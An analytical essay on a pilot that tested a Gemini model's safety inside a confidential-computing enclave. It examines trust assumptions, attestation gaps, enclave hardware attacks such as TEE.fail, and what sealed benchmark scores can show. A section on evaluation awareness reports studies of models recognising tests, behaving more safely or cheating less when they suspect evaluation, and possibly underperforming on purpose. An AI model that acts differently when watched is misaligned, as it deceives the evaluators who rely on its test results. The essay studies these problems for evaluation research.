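A model spread across GPUs has to pass intermediate results between them for every token. If it represents each token as 8,192 two-byte numbers, about 16 kilobytes cross the connection each time a token's results move from one GPU to the next. Those numbers depend on the prompt, so an operator who could read them might reconstruct what the evaluator had asked. They also depend on the weights, so the model's owner has a reason to hide them too. The traffic between GPUs therefore has to be encrypted, as well as each GPU's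 link to its CPU.

Every machine in the cluster also has to prove what software it is running before the others send it any data. Otherwise, a machine with altered software would receive readable data even over a perfectly encrypted connection. Encryption could also add more overhead than in the pilot, because data between GPUs crosses a boundary with every token instead of once at the start, so NVIDIA's figure of under 5% may not apply.

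Trask and colleagues next plan to use a cluster of H100 or newer B200 chips with encrypted connections. They want to combine it with deferred execution, in which an evaluator writes instructions for examining a model and the enclave carries them out later, without showing the evaluator how the model is built. In 2024 they listed more ordinary problems, such as scheduling large jobs across several enclaves, tracking progress and dividing the bill.

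### Who paid

AVERI worked without pay, but it accepts API credits from Google DeepMind, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. Although the credits can't pay salaries, they save AVERI money on testing, so it is not fully financially independent of these companies.

Unpaid auditing is also hard to sustain if audits become common. An Illinois law that AVERI endorsed will require large AI developers to commission independent audits from January 1, 2028. Brundage suggested that the industry could pool its money, or that "auditees can pay but not select" their auditor. The second idea would address Bak-Coleman's worry about evaluators who hope to be invited back. Brundage was most confident that an auditor should have an explicit policy on funding, because without one it could drift into taking the companies' money and lowering its standards, as he thinks happened in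 financial auditing.

OpenMined credits Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, with supporting the work from early prototypes to the pilot. Google, Microsoft, Twitter and Meta were among the early funders of PySyft, and Andrew Trask lists both Google and OpenMined as affiliations on the technical account. OpenMined, which wrote the software standing between Google and the evaluators, therefore had ties to Google. The partners have not disclosed who paid for the cloud machine, or whether anyone was paid for MLCommons' prompts or Singapore's test.

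## What still has to be trusted

Trask and colleagues admit three shortfalls in the pilot. AVERI could not check all the code that ran Gemini, outsiders could not rebuild the operating system that Google supplied for the enclave, and a Google service verified the machine. Even if Google had corrected all three, the evaluators would still have had to trust the chip makers, whoever controlled the building, and PySyft.

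Nearly all of these assumptions concern the prompts. Google kept its weights on its own cloud, under its own operating system, and AVERI received only text. Google had to trust PySyft not to release the weights, but it controlled almost everything else. AVERI, however, sent its prompts to a machine that Google housed and had largely programmed. MLCommons shared the risk because the prompts came from its reserve set.

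### Gemini code that AVERI could not read

Limiting Google's hidden code to an allowlist of functions that cannot reach the network would have required running Gemini with only layers found in open-source libraries. Trask and colleagues call this "too significant of an engineering challenge for this project". Google therefore kept some of its own functions, and AVERI could not read all of them or check them against an allowlist.

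Trask and colleagues do not state how much code this was. It could have been a few functions that speed up arithmetic on the GPU, or most of the software they call the "Gemini runtime library stack". A competent reviewer might read a few functions in a day, but a complete library for serving a model could take weeks. Google also loaded "DAT verification keys and security realm configurations" along with the weights, and Trask and colleagues explain neither term.

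If Singapore's institute used the same setup, both evaluators had to trust this inference code not to leak their prompts. The code has to read every prompt, and neither encryption nor attestation restricts what it does with the prompt afterward. The prompts reached the model server through a channel within the machine, but Trask and colleagues do not say whether anything stopped the server from opening other connections.

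Confidential Space partly protects against accidental leaks, such as those from a server that logs every request. Google Cloud says the system has cloud logging switched off. A log file on its encrypted temporary disk would probably have become unreadable once the machine shut down. These measures do much less against code written to send the prompts out.

AVERI knew about the unread code and accepted the setup, so the arrangement was honest, and AVERI was entitled to decide that the risk was acceptable for these prompts. But outsiders can't learn from its consent what the code did. Trask and colleagues don't say whether MLCommons or Singapore's institute accepted the same condition.

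Google could remove this assumption by finishing the rewrite, or reduce it by confining the model server so that it could connect only to PySyft. An easier option would be to let a reviewer whom both sides trust read the code under a confidentiality agreement. AVERI would still have to trust the reviewer's competence, and it would need a hash to confirm that the enclave was running the code the reviewer had read. Google has already had other parts of the system reviewed this way. Pey and colleagues at NCC Group, which Google hired in 2025, reviewed the source code of the launcher, which starts the container.

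### An operating system that outsiders cannot rebuild

Google publishes the source code of the enclave's operating system and the hashes that a genuine copy should produce. Trask and colleagues add that someone outside Google has validated the build process, though they do not name the validator. But Google feeds private signing keys into each build, so anyone who builds the same source without those keys gets a different file and therefore a different hash.

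Suppose a rogue team at Google added a few lines that copied prompts out of the enclave, built the altered system, and published its hash as the new reference value. AVERI would find a genuine Intel processor, a hash that matched the published one, and public source code with nothing suspicious in it. If the builds were reproducible, outsiders could expose the substitution. The external validation makes such a scheme harder, because the team would have to get around an approved process. But AVERI can't use it to confirm that the file on its machine came from the published source.

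Outsiders probably could not rebuild the firmware that starts the virtual machine either, though Trask and colleagues do not mention this. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, written by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, explains that Google publishes and signs this firmware as a compiled program but withholds the source code. Outsiders can confirm that they have the firmware Google intended to run, but they would have to reverse-engineer it to learn what it does.

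The same author describes a related gap involving the tables that a host gives a virtual machine at startup to describe its hardware. These tables can contain code that the machine's kernel runs. Researchers have shown that a malicious host can use this code to reach an enclave's protected memory, and a security company reproduced the attack on AMD hardware. Intel's technology can record the tables in a measurement register, but at the time of writing, Google published no signed reference values for them, so a verifier had nothing official to compare the record with. The attack requires control of the host, which Google had in the pilot.

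Reproducible systems of this kind already exist. In *Reproducible builds for confidential computing*, Poll and Meyer argue that every part of the trusted computing base must be open source and reproducible, and they demonstrate operating systems that anyone can rebuild and check. Google's signing keys are a practical obstacle, but Google could probably get around it by measuring the system without its signatures and publishing those separately. It would also have to release the firmware's source code and build tools, or evaluators would still be trusting a layer they could not read.

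### A Google service that checked Google's machine

In the general design, each party verifies the enclave's report itself, so nobody has to trust a "central verification service". The pilot instead relied on Google's services to sign and verify the report, which Trask and colleagues acknowledge "increases the trust placed in it". If the service had been run dishonestly or broken into, it could have issued a valid token for a machine running different software or one with no protection at all. AVERI would then have seen a correct signature and sent its prompts to that machine.

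Google Cloud did not design Confidential Space to protect customers from Google. Its threat model covers a malicious customer who runs the program, a malicious data owner, and an attacker who sends false information to the attestation service. It treats the hypervisor, the virtual TPM, the virtual machine's firmware and the attestation service as trusted infrastructure, and it excludes attacks on Google Cloud. It also covers an attacker who replaces the firmware and restarts the machine, which could let the attacker report any measurements they choose. Google's hypervisor defends against this by loading a clean copy of the firmware at every restart. This protects customers, such as two banks, from each other, but it doesn't protect AVERI from whoever controls the hypervisor.

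Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* confirms that Intel's hardware protects the startup measurements on TDX machines, so AVERI could in principle have checked Intel's signature directly. Intel's free attestation service was a simpler alternative. *Innovate with Confidential Computing* (Kolga and Lo, 2025) announced it as "operator-independent attestation" for customers who need the company that verifies the machine to be separate from the one that runs it. Rene Kolga also co-wrote the pilot's technical account.

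The partners may have had a practical reason for not using Intel's verification service. In July 2025, the service worked with Confidential Space on Google's C3 machines, whereas the pilot used an A3. But the security firm CENSUS evaluated early-access A3 machines using Intel's and NVIDIA's verification services, and Intel documents a combined check of the processor and the GPU. So the components existed, although Google may not have supported this combination in Confidential Space by the summer of 2026. Trask and colleagues do not explain the choice.

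Using Intel's service to check a machine would prevent Google from simply asserting that the machine had passed, but the check would still rely on Google. Intel's service compares the machine's measurements with reference values that it downloads from Google and that Google has signed, so an insider who altered those values could make the service accept altered firmware. The evaluators would still need reproducible builds to work out the correct values for themselves. After testing Confidential Space with Intel's service and with data stored on Amazon's cloud, Pey and colleagues concluded that this arrangement "eliminates the need to place implicit trust in Google", which seems too strong given their own list of threats.

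### A cloud operator with an interest in the result

Trask and colleagues' argument for enclaves assumes that the cloud operator and the chip maker will not collude against the user. This is reasonable for a hospital that rents a machine from Google, since neither Google nor Intel has much use for its patient records. In the pilot, however, the cloud operator and the model owner belonged to the same company, and AVERI wanted to keep the prompts from the model owner. The operator therefore had a possible motive to collude that an ordinary cloud company would lack.

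Google also would not have needed Intel's help. Acting alone, it could have hidden a leak in the unread code, published a reference hash for an altered operating system, or issued a false token. The claim that two companies would have to conspire holds only if Google had corrected all three shortfalls and the hardware had no flaw that an operator could exploit alone.

The evaluators depended on Google even more because it also supplied the enclave's firmware, wrote its operating system, published the reference hashes, ran the service that compared them, and guarded the building. Google DeepMind and Google Cloud have different staff, and a DeepMind researcher presumably could not ask a cloud engineer to read a customer's memory. Google Cloud says that it limits and audits its staff's administrative access. These controls are a real barrier, but the evaluators could not inspect them, and both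 groups ultimately answer to the same management.

Running the enclave on another company's cloud, as in the 2024 trial, would remove this conflict of interest, but Google would then have to trust a competitor's staff and buildings with its weights. Whoever houses the machine is in the best position to attack it. A data centre that neither side owns would be fairer, but both sides would have to trust its operator.

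### Keys and firmware at the chip makers

Anyone who relies on attestation must trust Intel and NVIDIA to protect their signing keys and write sound firmware. Someone who obtained the keys could forge attestation reports, and a flaw in the closed firmware could expose a machine's memory even if its report was accurate.

The manufacturers partly limit this risk by tying the key that signs the report to the version of the chip's security firmware, so a machine running an old version cannot produce a report that shows a newer one. A verifier can then refuse every version with a known flaw, but this does not protect against flaws that nobody has reported.

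A government could also demand access. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* speculates that Intel and AMD keep the root secrets of every processor they sell. If so, a government with power over both the chip maker and the cloud operator could demand a machine's keys from one and its encrypted data from the other. Its example is the national security letter, a secret US demand for records, of which the government issued more than 11,000 in 2023. These letters cover records about customers, not the contents of their computers, so the example is a poor one, though a court order might reach further.

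This possibility matters most for Singapore's institute, which tests models for a government. Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters* lists three zones for the type of machine that AVERI used, two in the United States and one in Europe. If Singapore's institute used the same type, and Google had not added a zone in Singapore, the institute's secret prompts left the country.

No available fix removes the dependence on chip makers, because any enclave needs somebody to make the processor and certify its keys.

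### TEE.fail and other attacks on enclave hardware

In October 2025, researchers showed that an operator could defeat an enclave without the chip maker's help. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack, which works on current server processors from Intel and AMD. It requires physical access to the server's memory and control of the host's operating system. The researchers built their equipment for under $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the attack takes about 15 minutes.

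On an Intel machine with fully updated security software, researchers extracted the key that links Intel's certificate to the machine's signed reports. With this key they could sign a false report for any computer, including one with no enclave. They forged a report with nonsensical measurements, and Intel's standard check gave it the highest trust rating. A user who receives such a report can no longer tell what the machine is running, so the guarantee of veracity fails. Privacy also fails once the user sends secrets to an unprotected machine.

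Better protection for that one key would not solve the problem, because Chuang and colleagues also took secret keys directly from ordinary programs running in enclaves, including one on AMD's newest SEV-SNP processors. They passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting a report from a GPU in a different computer as their own, and then ran AI programs with no protection. They did not have to break the GPU itself, because they had already compromised the processor that was supposed to verify the rest of the machine.

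The pilot's machine has a processor from an affected generation. Chuang and colleagues used fifth-generation Intel Xeon processors, but Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also lists the fourth generation as affected. Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* gives the processor in AVERI's machine type as Sapphire Rapids, Intel's name for the fourth generation. Two other attacks from autumn 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, do not apply directly, because Intel describes both as specific to the previous generation and its older type of memory.

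Neither manufacturer plans to fix the problem in the affected chips. Intel says its technology does not promise to prevent physical attacks of this kind, and it told the researchers that it could not repair the memory encryption with a software update. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. Chuang and colleagues trace the weakness to a design trade-off. Intel's older enclaves had stronger memory encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel weakened the encryption to protect up to a terabyte, and a language model needs the larger capacity.

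A second line of research concerns attacks that require no physical access. Researchers at the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA, and Google reported that a malicious cloud host can infer sensitive data from a TDX machine by observing parts of the processor that the enclave shares with other programs. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to their work. The attacker needs control of the host's software. The attack breaks privacy but leaves attestation valid, so a user would get no warning.

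Intel replies that programs inside the enclave can prevent this if their developers follow its guidance. The attack requires a program that reads different parts of memory depending on the secret it is processing. A language model may do this when it looks up pieces of a prompt in its vocabulary. In the pilot, Google's developers would have had to write the defence into software that AVERI could not fully read.

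### Why the building matters

The chip makers' exclusion of physical attacks is reasonable for most cloud customers. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control. A criminal with $1,000 of equipment would have great difficulty reaching a particular server. But the guards and technicians work for Google, so they could not protect AVERI's prompts from Google itself. The attack also requires control of the host's operating system, which Google has.

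The cloud operator also chooses which physical machine runs each job. Dionna Glaze, who used to work on confidential computing at Google, points out in *Move fast, make shit* that an operator only needs to extract the secrets of one machine and then send the target's job there. If this had happened, AVERI would have seen a normal attestation and had no reason to object.

Most of the proposed defences address a different problem, which is that the machine might be on a stranger's premises. Since the attack became public, some projects have begun to verify that an enclave sits in a recognised data centre. Intel likewise says that owners can show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold. AVERI already knew that its machine was on Google's cloud, and confirming this would not have told it whether Google had opened the machine's case.

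Chuang and colleagues suggest a stricter approach that could help, in which users accept only specific processors that they know to be in secure places. An evaluator could have an independent inspector examine one server, seal it and keep watch over it, and then reject reports from any other server. The inspector would also have to address earlier tampering, because a key extracted before the inspection might still work. Intel has published a scheme in which a factory reset gives a machine a new identity and invalidates earlier endorsements, but the tools were not yet available at the time of the Ritual article.

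Google had little reason to attack its own hardware in this pilot. Several people would have had to know about the attack, and the unread code and the attestation service were easier to exploit. The risk matters more once Google has fixed those two weaknesses, because physical attacks would remain possible for as long as the affected chips are in use.

### PySyft and the people behind it

Both sides depended on PySyft. If it ran code that one party had not approved, or sent results to the wrong recipient, it could expose AVERI's prompts or Google's weights. It is the only major component whose failure would put Google at about as much risk as the evaluators.

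PySyft's leading developer, Andrew Trask, is affiliated with both Google and OpenMined, so an evaluator could reasonably ask whether someone with ties to the model owner should write the software that mediates between the two sides. AVERI also had a connection to PySyft before choosing it. OpenMined thanks Miles Brundage of AVERI and William Isaac of Google DeepMind for helping to guide the project over the years.

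These ties matter less than they would for closed software, because anyone can read PySyft's source and could find a deliberate weakness. OpenMined says that scrutiny from AVERI and Singapore's institute made the system stronger, which suggests that both examined it. But public code can contain flaws that every reviewer misses, and Trask and colleagues report no independent security audit of the version they used or of syft-restrict. An audit by a firm unconnected to either side, together with a build that outsiders could reproduce, would largely resolve the concern about Trask's two affiliations.

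### "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts"

Isaac and colleagues state in the announcement that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", and OpenMined writes that Google DeepMind "was unable to see" them. The announcement mentions none of the three shortfalls, although it directs readers to the technical account, which describes them. The technical account is inconsistent. In its summary, Trask and colleagues promise "cryptographic guarantees" that the model owner does not receive the prompts, but in the discussion, where they admit the shortfalls, they describe the method as "minimizing the danger" of a compromise.

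The evidence supports the second wording. Google had at least three ways to read a prompt without breaking the encryption or conspiring with Intel, so "cannot" is too strong. There is no sign that Google used any of them. It would be accurate to say that Google had no routine access to the prompts and would have had to tamper with its own software or services to read them.

A defender of the pilot could argue that Google had strong reasons not to tamper. The partners had legal agreements, and Google sells confidential computing to customers who would leave if they learned that it had faked an attestation. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* quotes Glaze making this argument about cloud companies in general. She thinks that enclaves cannot eliminate the need to trust the host and that their real purpose is to make disclosure too expensive. She writes that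 ordering staff to steal from customers makes no business sense because "one whistleblower destroys your multi-billion dollar business".

The enclave also made cheating harder than it is in an ordinary API test, where someone who wants the prompts may only have to keep a log. In the pilot, they would have had to plan the theft, alter a program or service, and get the change past colleagues. These obstacles would prevent most accidents and probably stop most curious employees.

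This is a good defence of the pilot, but it doesn't justify the word "cannot". If Google's reputation helps keep the prompts safe, the evaluators are still trusting Google, though with less at risk than before. Google would also risk its reputation by breaking an ordinary promise not to log prompts, so the pilot's own contribution is to make that promise harder to break.

The defence also weakens as the prompts become more valuable. Isaac and colleagues expect the method to be particularly important for cybersecurity tests and for government bodies. A government agency with classified prompts would have to consider more than Google's commercial interests. Pey and colleagues' list of threats to Confidential Space includes a cloud-provider insider coerced by a foreign state, and such a person would care little about Google's reputation.

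That agency should insist on resolving the problem of the unread code before it sends anything, because that code handles every prompt directly. Replacing Google's attestation service with Intel's looks like the cheapest improvement, since Intel's is free and already works on some of Google's machines. The agency might still prefer hardware in a building that Google does not control.

The table below shows what each side could have lost if an assumption was false. It groups Singapore's institute with AVERI because both presumably used the same setup.

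| What has to be true | AVERI, MLCommons and Singapore's institute | Google DeepMind | What would remove or reduce the need for trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unread Gemini code does not leak | Prompts and answers | Nothing; Google wrote the code | An open-source rewrite, a confined model server, or a neutral reviewer |
| The operating system and firmware do only what they should | Prompts and answers | Little; both came from Google | Published source and reproducible builds for both |
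| Google's attestation service reports honestly | Prompts, if they go to the wrong machine | Little; the service is Google's | Direct checks of Intel's report, or Intel's service with independently derived hashes |
| The cloud operator does not help the model owner | Prompts and answers | Nothing on its own cloud; on another company's, its weights would be at risk | A neutral data centre, whose operator both sides would have to trust |
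| Intel and NVIDIA protect their keys and write sound firmware | Prompts, and any assurance about what is running | Little on its own hardware | No complete remedy; rejecting old firmware and revoked certificates helps |
| Nobody with access to the server attacks the hardware | Prompts, and any assurance about what is running | Little; an outsider would have to get into Google's building | An inspected and sealed machine in independent custody, or redesigned chips |
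| PySyft enforces approvals and sends results to the right party | Prompts and answers | Weights | An independent audit and a reproducible build |

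## What a score from a sealed test shows

Even if all these assumptions held and nobody at Google could have read a prompt, the enclave would directly support only the conclusion that the evaluator can safely use the questions again. Isaac and colleagues describe the pilot as a way of "building trust in proprietary model benchmarks", but a reader could easily read too much into a score and conclude that the model had never seen the questions, that customers get the same model, or that the model is safe.

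### Whether the model had seen the prompts

A model learns from a prompt only if someone trains it on that prompt afterwards, and Google had finished training these weights before it loaded them. Even if every prompt had leaked during the run, the model being tested could not have been contaminated. AVERI would have got an equally uncontaminated result through Google's ordinary API, although Google could then have noticed the test and tightened its filters partway through.

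Whether Gemini had seen the prompts therefore depends on what happened to them before the test. Trask and colleagues write that no model had processed these reserve prompts and that the suppliers worked under "strict non-disclosure and origination requirements". They don't explain "origination", but it presumably means that the suppliers had to write new prompts, not copy old ones. A writer who used a commercial chatbot to polish a draft would have revealed it to the chatbot's owner, and a supplier might sell similar prompts to AI companies for safety training. There is no sign that either happened here, but the enclave's signed report would look the same if it had.

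An evaluator can look for memorisation while the model is in the enclave. One way is to reword the prompts, which Schaeffer and colleagues found eliminated the gains from leaked mathematics problems. Another is to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. When they raised it from 0 to 1, the scores of heavily contaminated models fell by a factor of up to 40, while those of models with little contamination only roughly halved. The temperature check would probably work less well on a safety test, where a refusal is often only a sentence or two, because it affects short memorised answers less. In their largest model, the same change removed about 45% of the accuracy on memorised solutions of up to 100 tokens and nearly all of it at 400 tokens.

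### Whether the evaluator can use the prompts again

If the enclave kept the prompts secret, AVERI can give the next Gemini model the same prompts and compare the two results directly. Reusing them saves money and avoids the risk that a new set would be harder or easier than the old one.

AVERI can also check for leaks without trusting the enclave, by comparing the next model's results on the old prompts with its results on fresh ones, as MLCommons does to detect overfitting. Suppose the next Gemini gives violating answers to 2% of 1,000 reused prompts and to 5% of 1,000 fresh prompts of similar difficulty. The gap is about 3.7 times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be chance. With only 100 prompts in each set, the same gap would be about 1.2 standard errors and could easily be chance. The comparison can't show how the prompts leaked, and it can detect a leak only after the leak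 has distorted a score.

### Whether customers get the same model

Trask and colleagues describe no way to confirm that the weights Google loaded were the ones behind its public service. A company could submit a more cautious version than the one it sells, much as Meta reportedly entered a different version of Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena from the one it released. The company could also try many versions on its own machines and submit the best-behaved one. Google had little reason to do either for a confidential report, but it would have a reason if the score were public.

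It would help if Google published a hash of the weights on the day it released a model, which it could do without revealing the weights. The enclave would hash the weights as they loaded, as Duddu and He's system does, and the evaluator would compare the two hashes. A match would prove that Google had not prepared special weights after publishing the hash. A later evaluator could also confirm that it was testing the same weights.

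A matching hash would not prove that customers' prompts go to the hashed weights. The public service would have to produce its own signed reports to show that. A hash is also stricter than it needs to be, because storing the same weights in a different number format changes it completely. If the public service runs a version compressed to save money or adapted to Google's own chips, the hashes won't match even though the models behave almost identically. Google would then have to vouch for the conversion.

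Customers also use more than the weights. A company usually puts its own instructions, called a system prompt, ahead of the customer's text, and it may add filters that block some requests or answers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a later model, lists account monitoring after launch and safeguards that run while the model is answering, both separately from training. Trask and colleagues don't say whether any filter or system prompt ran in the enclave. If none did, the test may have made Gemini look less safe than the public service. A stricter system prompt than the public one would have made it look safer with the same weights, and AVERI could not read all the code that might have contained one. Google can also change its filters and instructions any time after a test, or update the weights and publish a new hash.

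Ghosh and colleagues say that AILuminate results should be read strictly as measurements of a system, so a result from the enclave describes only what ran there. An evaluator could check how far it applies to the public service by sending AILuminate's 1,200 published practice prompts to both. If the model in the enclave gave 20 violating answers and the public service gave 70, the two would clearly differ, but the evaluator would not know whether the weights, the instructions or the filters were responsible. A close match would be reassuring but not conclusive, because a company could recognise the published prompts and treat them specially.

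### Whether a good score means a safe model

Keeping a test secret doesn't fix a bad design, and even a well-designed test covers only part of what people mean by safety. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that AILuminate's single-prompt format misses hazards that emerge over a longer conversation. A model could refuse to explain how to make a weapon when asked outright but still give the steps one at a time over ten messages. The score counts only violating answers, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score despite being useless.

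The number of prompts limits the conclusion too. If a model's true failure rate is p, its chance of getting through n independent prompts without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

A model with no failures on 1,000 prompts could therefore still fail 0.3% of the time, or 3,000 times in a million requests. This limit applies only to requests like those in the test. Trask and colleagues don't give the number of prompts AVERI used, so readers could not calculate the limit for Gemini even if they knew it had passed every prompt.

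### A model tuned on the practice prompts

Suppose a company trains its model on AILuminate's practice prompts, and the model's rate of violating answers on 1,000 secret prompts from the same hazard categories falls from 8% to 3.5%. The result could be contaminated even though the company never saw a secret prompt and used the practice set as MLCommons intended, because training on close variants of test items also counts as contamination. MLCommons split its practice and official prompts at random, so some official prompts may differ from practice prompts by only a few words. Trask and colleagues don't say whether the reserve prompts came from the same pool.

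In this invented case, the evaluator compares the two sets and finds that 300 of the secret prompts have a close variant among the practice prompts.

| Secret prompts | Number | Violating answers before tuning | Violating answers after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a close variant in the practice set | 300 | 24 (8%) | 0 (0%) |
| Without one | 700 | 56 (8%) | 35 (5%) |
| All | 1,000 | 80 (8%) | 35 (3.5%) |

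The company did nothing wrong by tuning its model, but the tuning also contaminated the test. The model did improve on requests unlike those used in tuning, from 8% to 5%. But the headline figure of 3.5% is too low, because it includes 300 prompts that were close variants of the tuning prompts. The evaluator should either report 5% as the better estimate or remove the close variants before the test.

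Schaeffer and colleagues provide some evidence that practice can improve a model's performance on items it has not practised. They tuned their small models on the MATH training problems, which are separate from the test. Models whose earlier training had included few or no copies of the test became better at predicting the test solutions. They also changed the numbers in the problems so that no model could have seen them, and tuning improved the predictions in 14 of 17 conditions. But learning to solve mathematics problems differs from learning what to refuse, and a model can learn to refuse too much.

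Even the 5% failure rate may be too low, because the other 700 prompts came from the same suppliers and imitate the same kinds of user. The evaluator could add requests written by people who have never seen AILuminate, and harmless questions on the same subjects. If the model still failed 7% of the outsiders' requests, it would have learned mostly AILuminate's phrasing. If it also refused to explain how a vaccine works, the tuning would have made it more likely to refuse harmless questions without making it much safer.

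### Models that suspect a test

The enclave hides the prompts from the company, but the model has to read them in plain text. A blunt request for nerve gas instructions, with no conversation before it, still looks like a test. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* uses its title to mean a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, and describes two ways this ability can distort a result. A model may deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, or it may act more safely than it would in ordinary use.

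The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which took part in the 2024 enclave trial under its earlier name, also tests models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading that reasoning.

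A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) relies on this distinction to criticize what Anthropic has published about Mythos 5.2. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found that in 43% of audit transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. The figure for three earlier models was 32% to 36%. But as cheema complains, Anthropic gave little indication of whether the influence made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

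Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and that adding awareness reduced it. A small, tentative experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt's first line described the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With the same line, the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

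In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was measuring substantially improved its results if the description was correct and substantially worsened them if it was wrong.

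These findings may be compatible, because the line that changed Fable's behaviour also revealed that the benchmark measured behaviour. How a model interprets a test's purpose seems to matter more than whether it recognises a test. This is a problem for a benchmark like AILuminate, whose purpose is obvious from its prompts. A model that recognises a request for bomb instructions as a test can also infer which answer the evaluator wants. But none of these experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and Hsu and Arnesen and peralice studied agents carrying out tasks, not chatbots answering single questions. There is no evidence that the pilot's model behaved better because it suspected a test.

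Keeping the prompts secret makes it slightly harder for a model to recognise the test, since a company cannot train it on wording the company has never seen. The company can still train it on the practice prompts, which may teach it to recognise AILuminate's style. In a future test that let a model run commands, the enclave's unfamiliar software and lack of an internet connection could also be clues. An evaluator could estimate the effect by running each request twice, once with a statement that it is a safety test and once inside an ordinary-looking conversation, and reporting both failure rates. A large gap would suggest that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, but a small gap would be harder to interpret because the model might have recognised both versions as tests.

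### The cost of secrecy to outsiders

When a benchmark is public, people who had no part in making it can find its mistakes. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used program for grading MATH answers gave the benchmark's own correct solutions a score of only about 70%. They could check this because both the program and the solutions were open. They worked with the program's developers to fix the fault and warned that scores from before August 23, 2025 might be wrong. Nobody outside AVERI and its partners can check the pilot in this way.

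Small grading errors matter most when failures are rare. If a model fails on 0.5% of prompts and the graders catch every failure but wrongly flag 1% of the safe answers, the reported rate will be about 1.5%. Two-thirds of the reported failures would be the graders' mistakes, and an outsider who saw only the total could not tell. AVERI's representatives also sat on the MLCommons working groups that produced the grading criteria, so they presumably understood the criteria well. But this means AVERI applied criteria it had helped write, with no outside check.

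The case for keeping the prompts secret is still stronger. Publishing them would let outsiders check one result, but the prompts could then no longer be trusted to test later models. Some requests about weapons could also be dangerous to publish at any time.

But this argument covers only the prompts and the answers that would reveal them. An evaluator can still publish the number of prompts in each hazard category, the exact grading rules, and how often two graders working separately agreed. At the time of the test, it can also publish a hash of the full set of prompts, answers and grades. When it retires the prompts, it can release the harmless ones with their answers and grades, and outsiders can check them against the hash if the evaluator hashed each item separately. For prompts too dangerous ever to release, a second organisation with permission to read them could regrade a random sample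 and publish how often it disagreed.

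## Other ways to test a closed model

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most third-party assessments of AI models use only public information and products that anyone can try. Instead of using an enclave, an evaluator with secret prompts can also rely on a contract, send its staff to work inside the AI company, or use cryptography that doesn't depend on a trusted chip. Only some of these methods would have kept AVERI's prompts from Google.

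### Contracts and no-logging terms

The evaluator can send its prompts through the company's API and rely on the company's contractual promise not to store or train on them. This is cheap and works with a model of any size. The evaluator can also test the service that customers use, including its filters and hidden instructions, whereas in an enclave it tests whatever the owner loads.

The company knows which account the prompts come from, so it could treat those prompts differently. An evaluator could avoid this by opening an ordinary account under another name, but would then lose the no-logging terms, and the company's abuse detection might block the account.

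Companies also make such agreements for unreleased models. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of deception, offensive cybersecurity and laboratory planning, among other things.

The evaluator must then protect the company's secrets. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the staff working on an evaluation see the model's output. A company could adopt similar rules for an evaluator's prompts, but the evaluator could not check whether employees followed them.

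Contracts also affect what the public learns. Brundage and colleagues note that companies usually negotiate terms deal by deal and rarely publish them, and that developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. An enclave doesn't change this. The pilot protected AVERI's prompts better than an ordinary contract would have, but it still ended with a confidential report.

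*TRUCE* (2024) proposes private benchmarking, and in one version a third party that everyone trusts hosts both the model and the test. This would remove the conflict of interest that Google had as both cloud operator and model owner. But the owner would have to give the host its weights, and probably few organisations could both run a leading model and protect it from theft.

### Evaluators inside the company

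In March 2025, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* called on-site evaluation "the preferred but currently unfeasible format". By late 2026, two of the largest AI companies had begun to try it.

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR staff "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six-member team uses Anthropic's equipment and works in its offices. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require some redactions.

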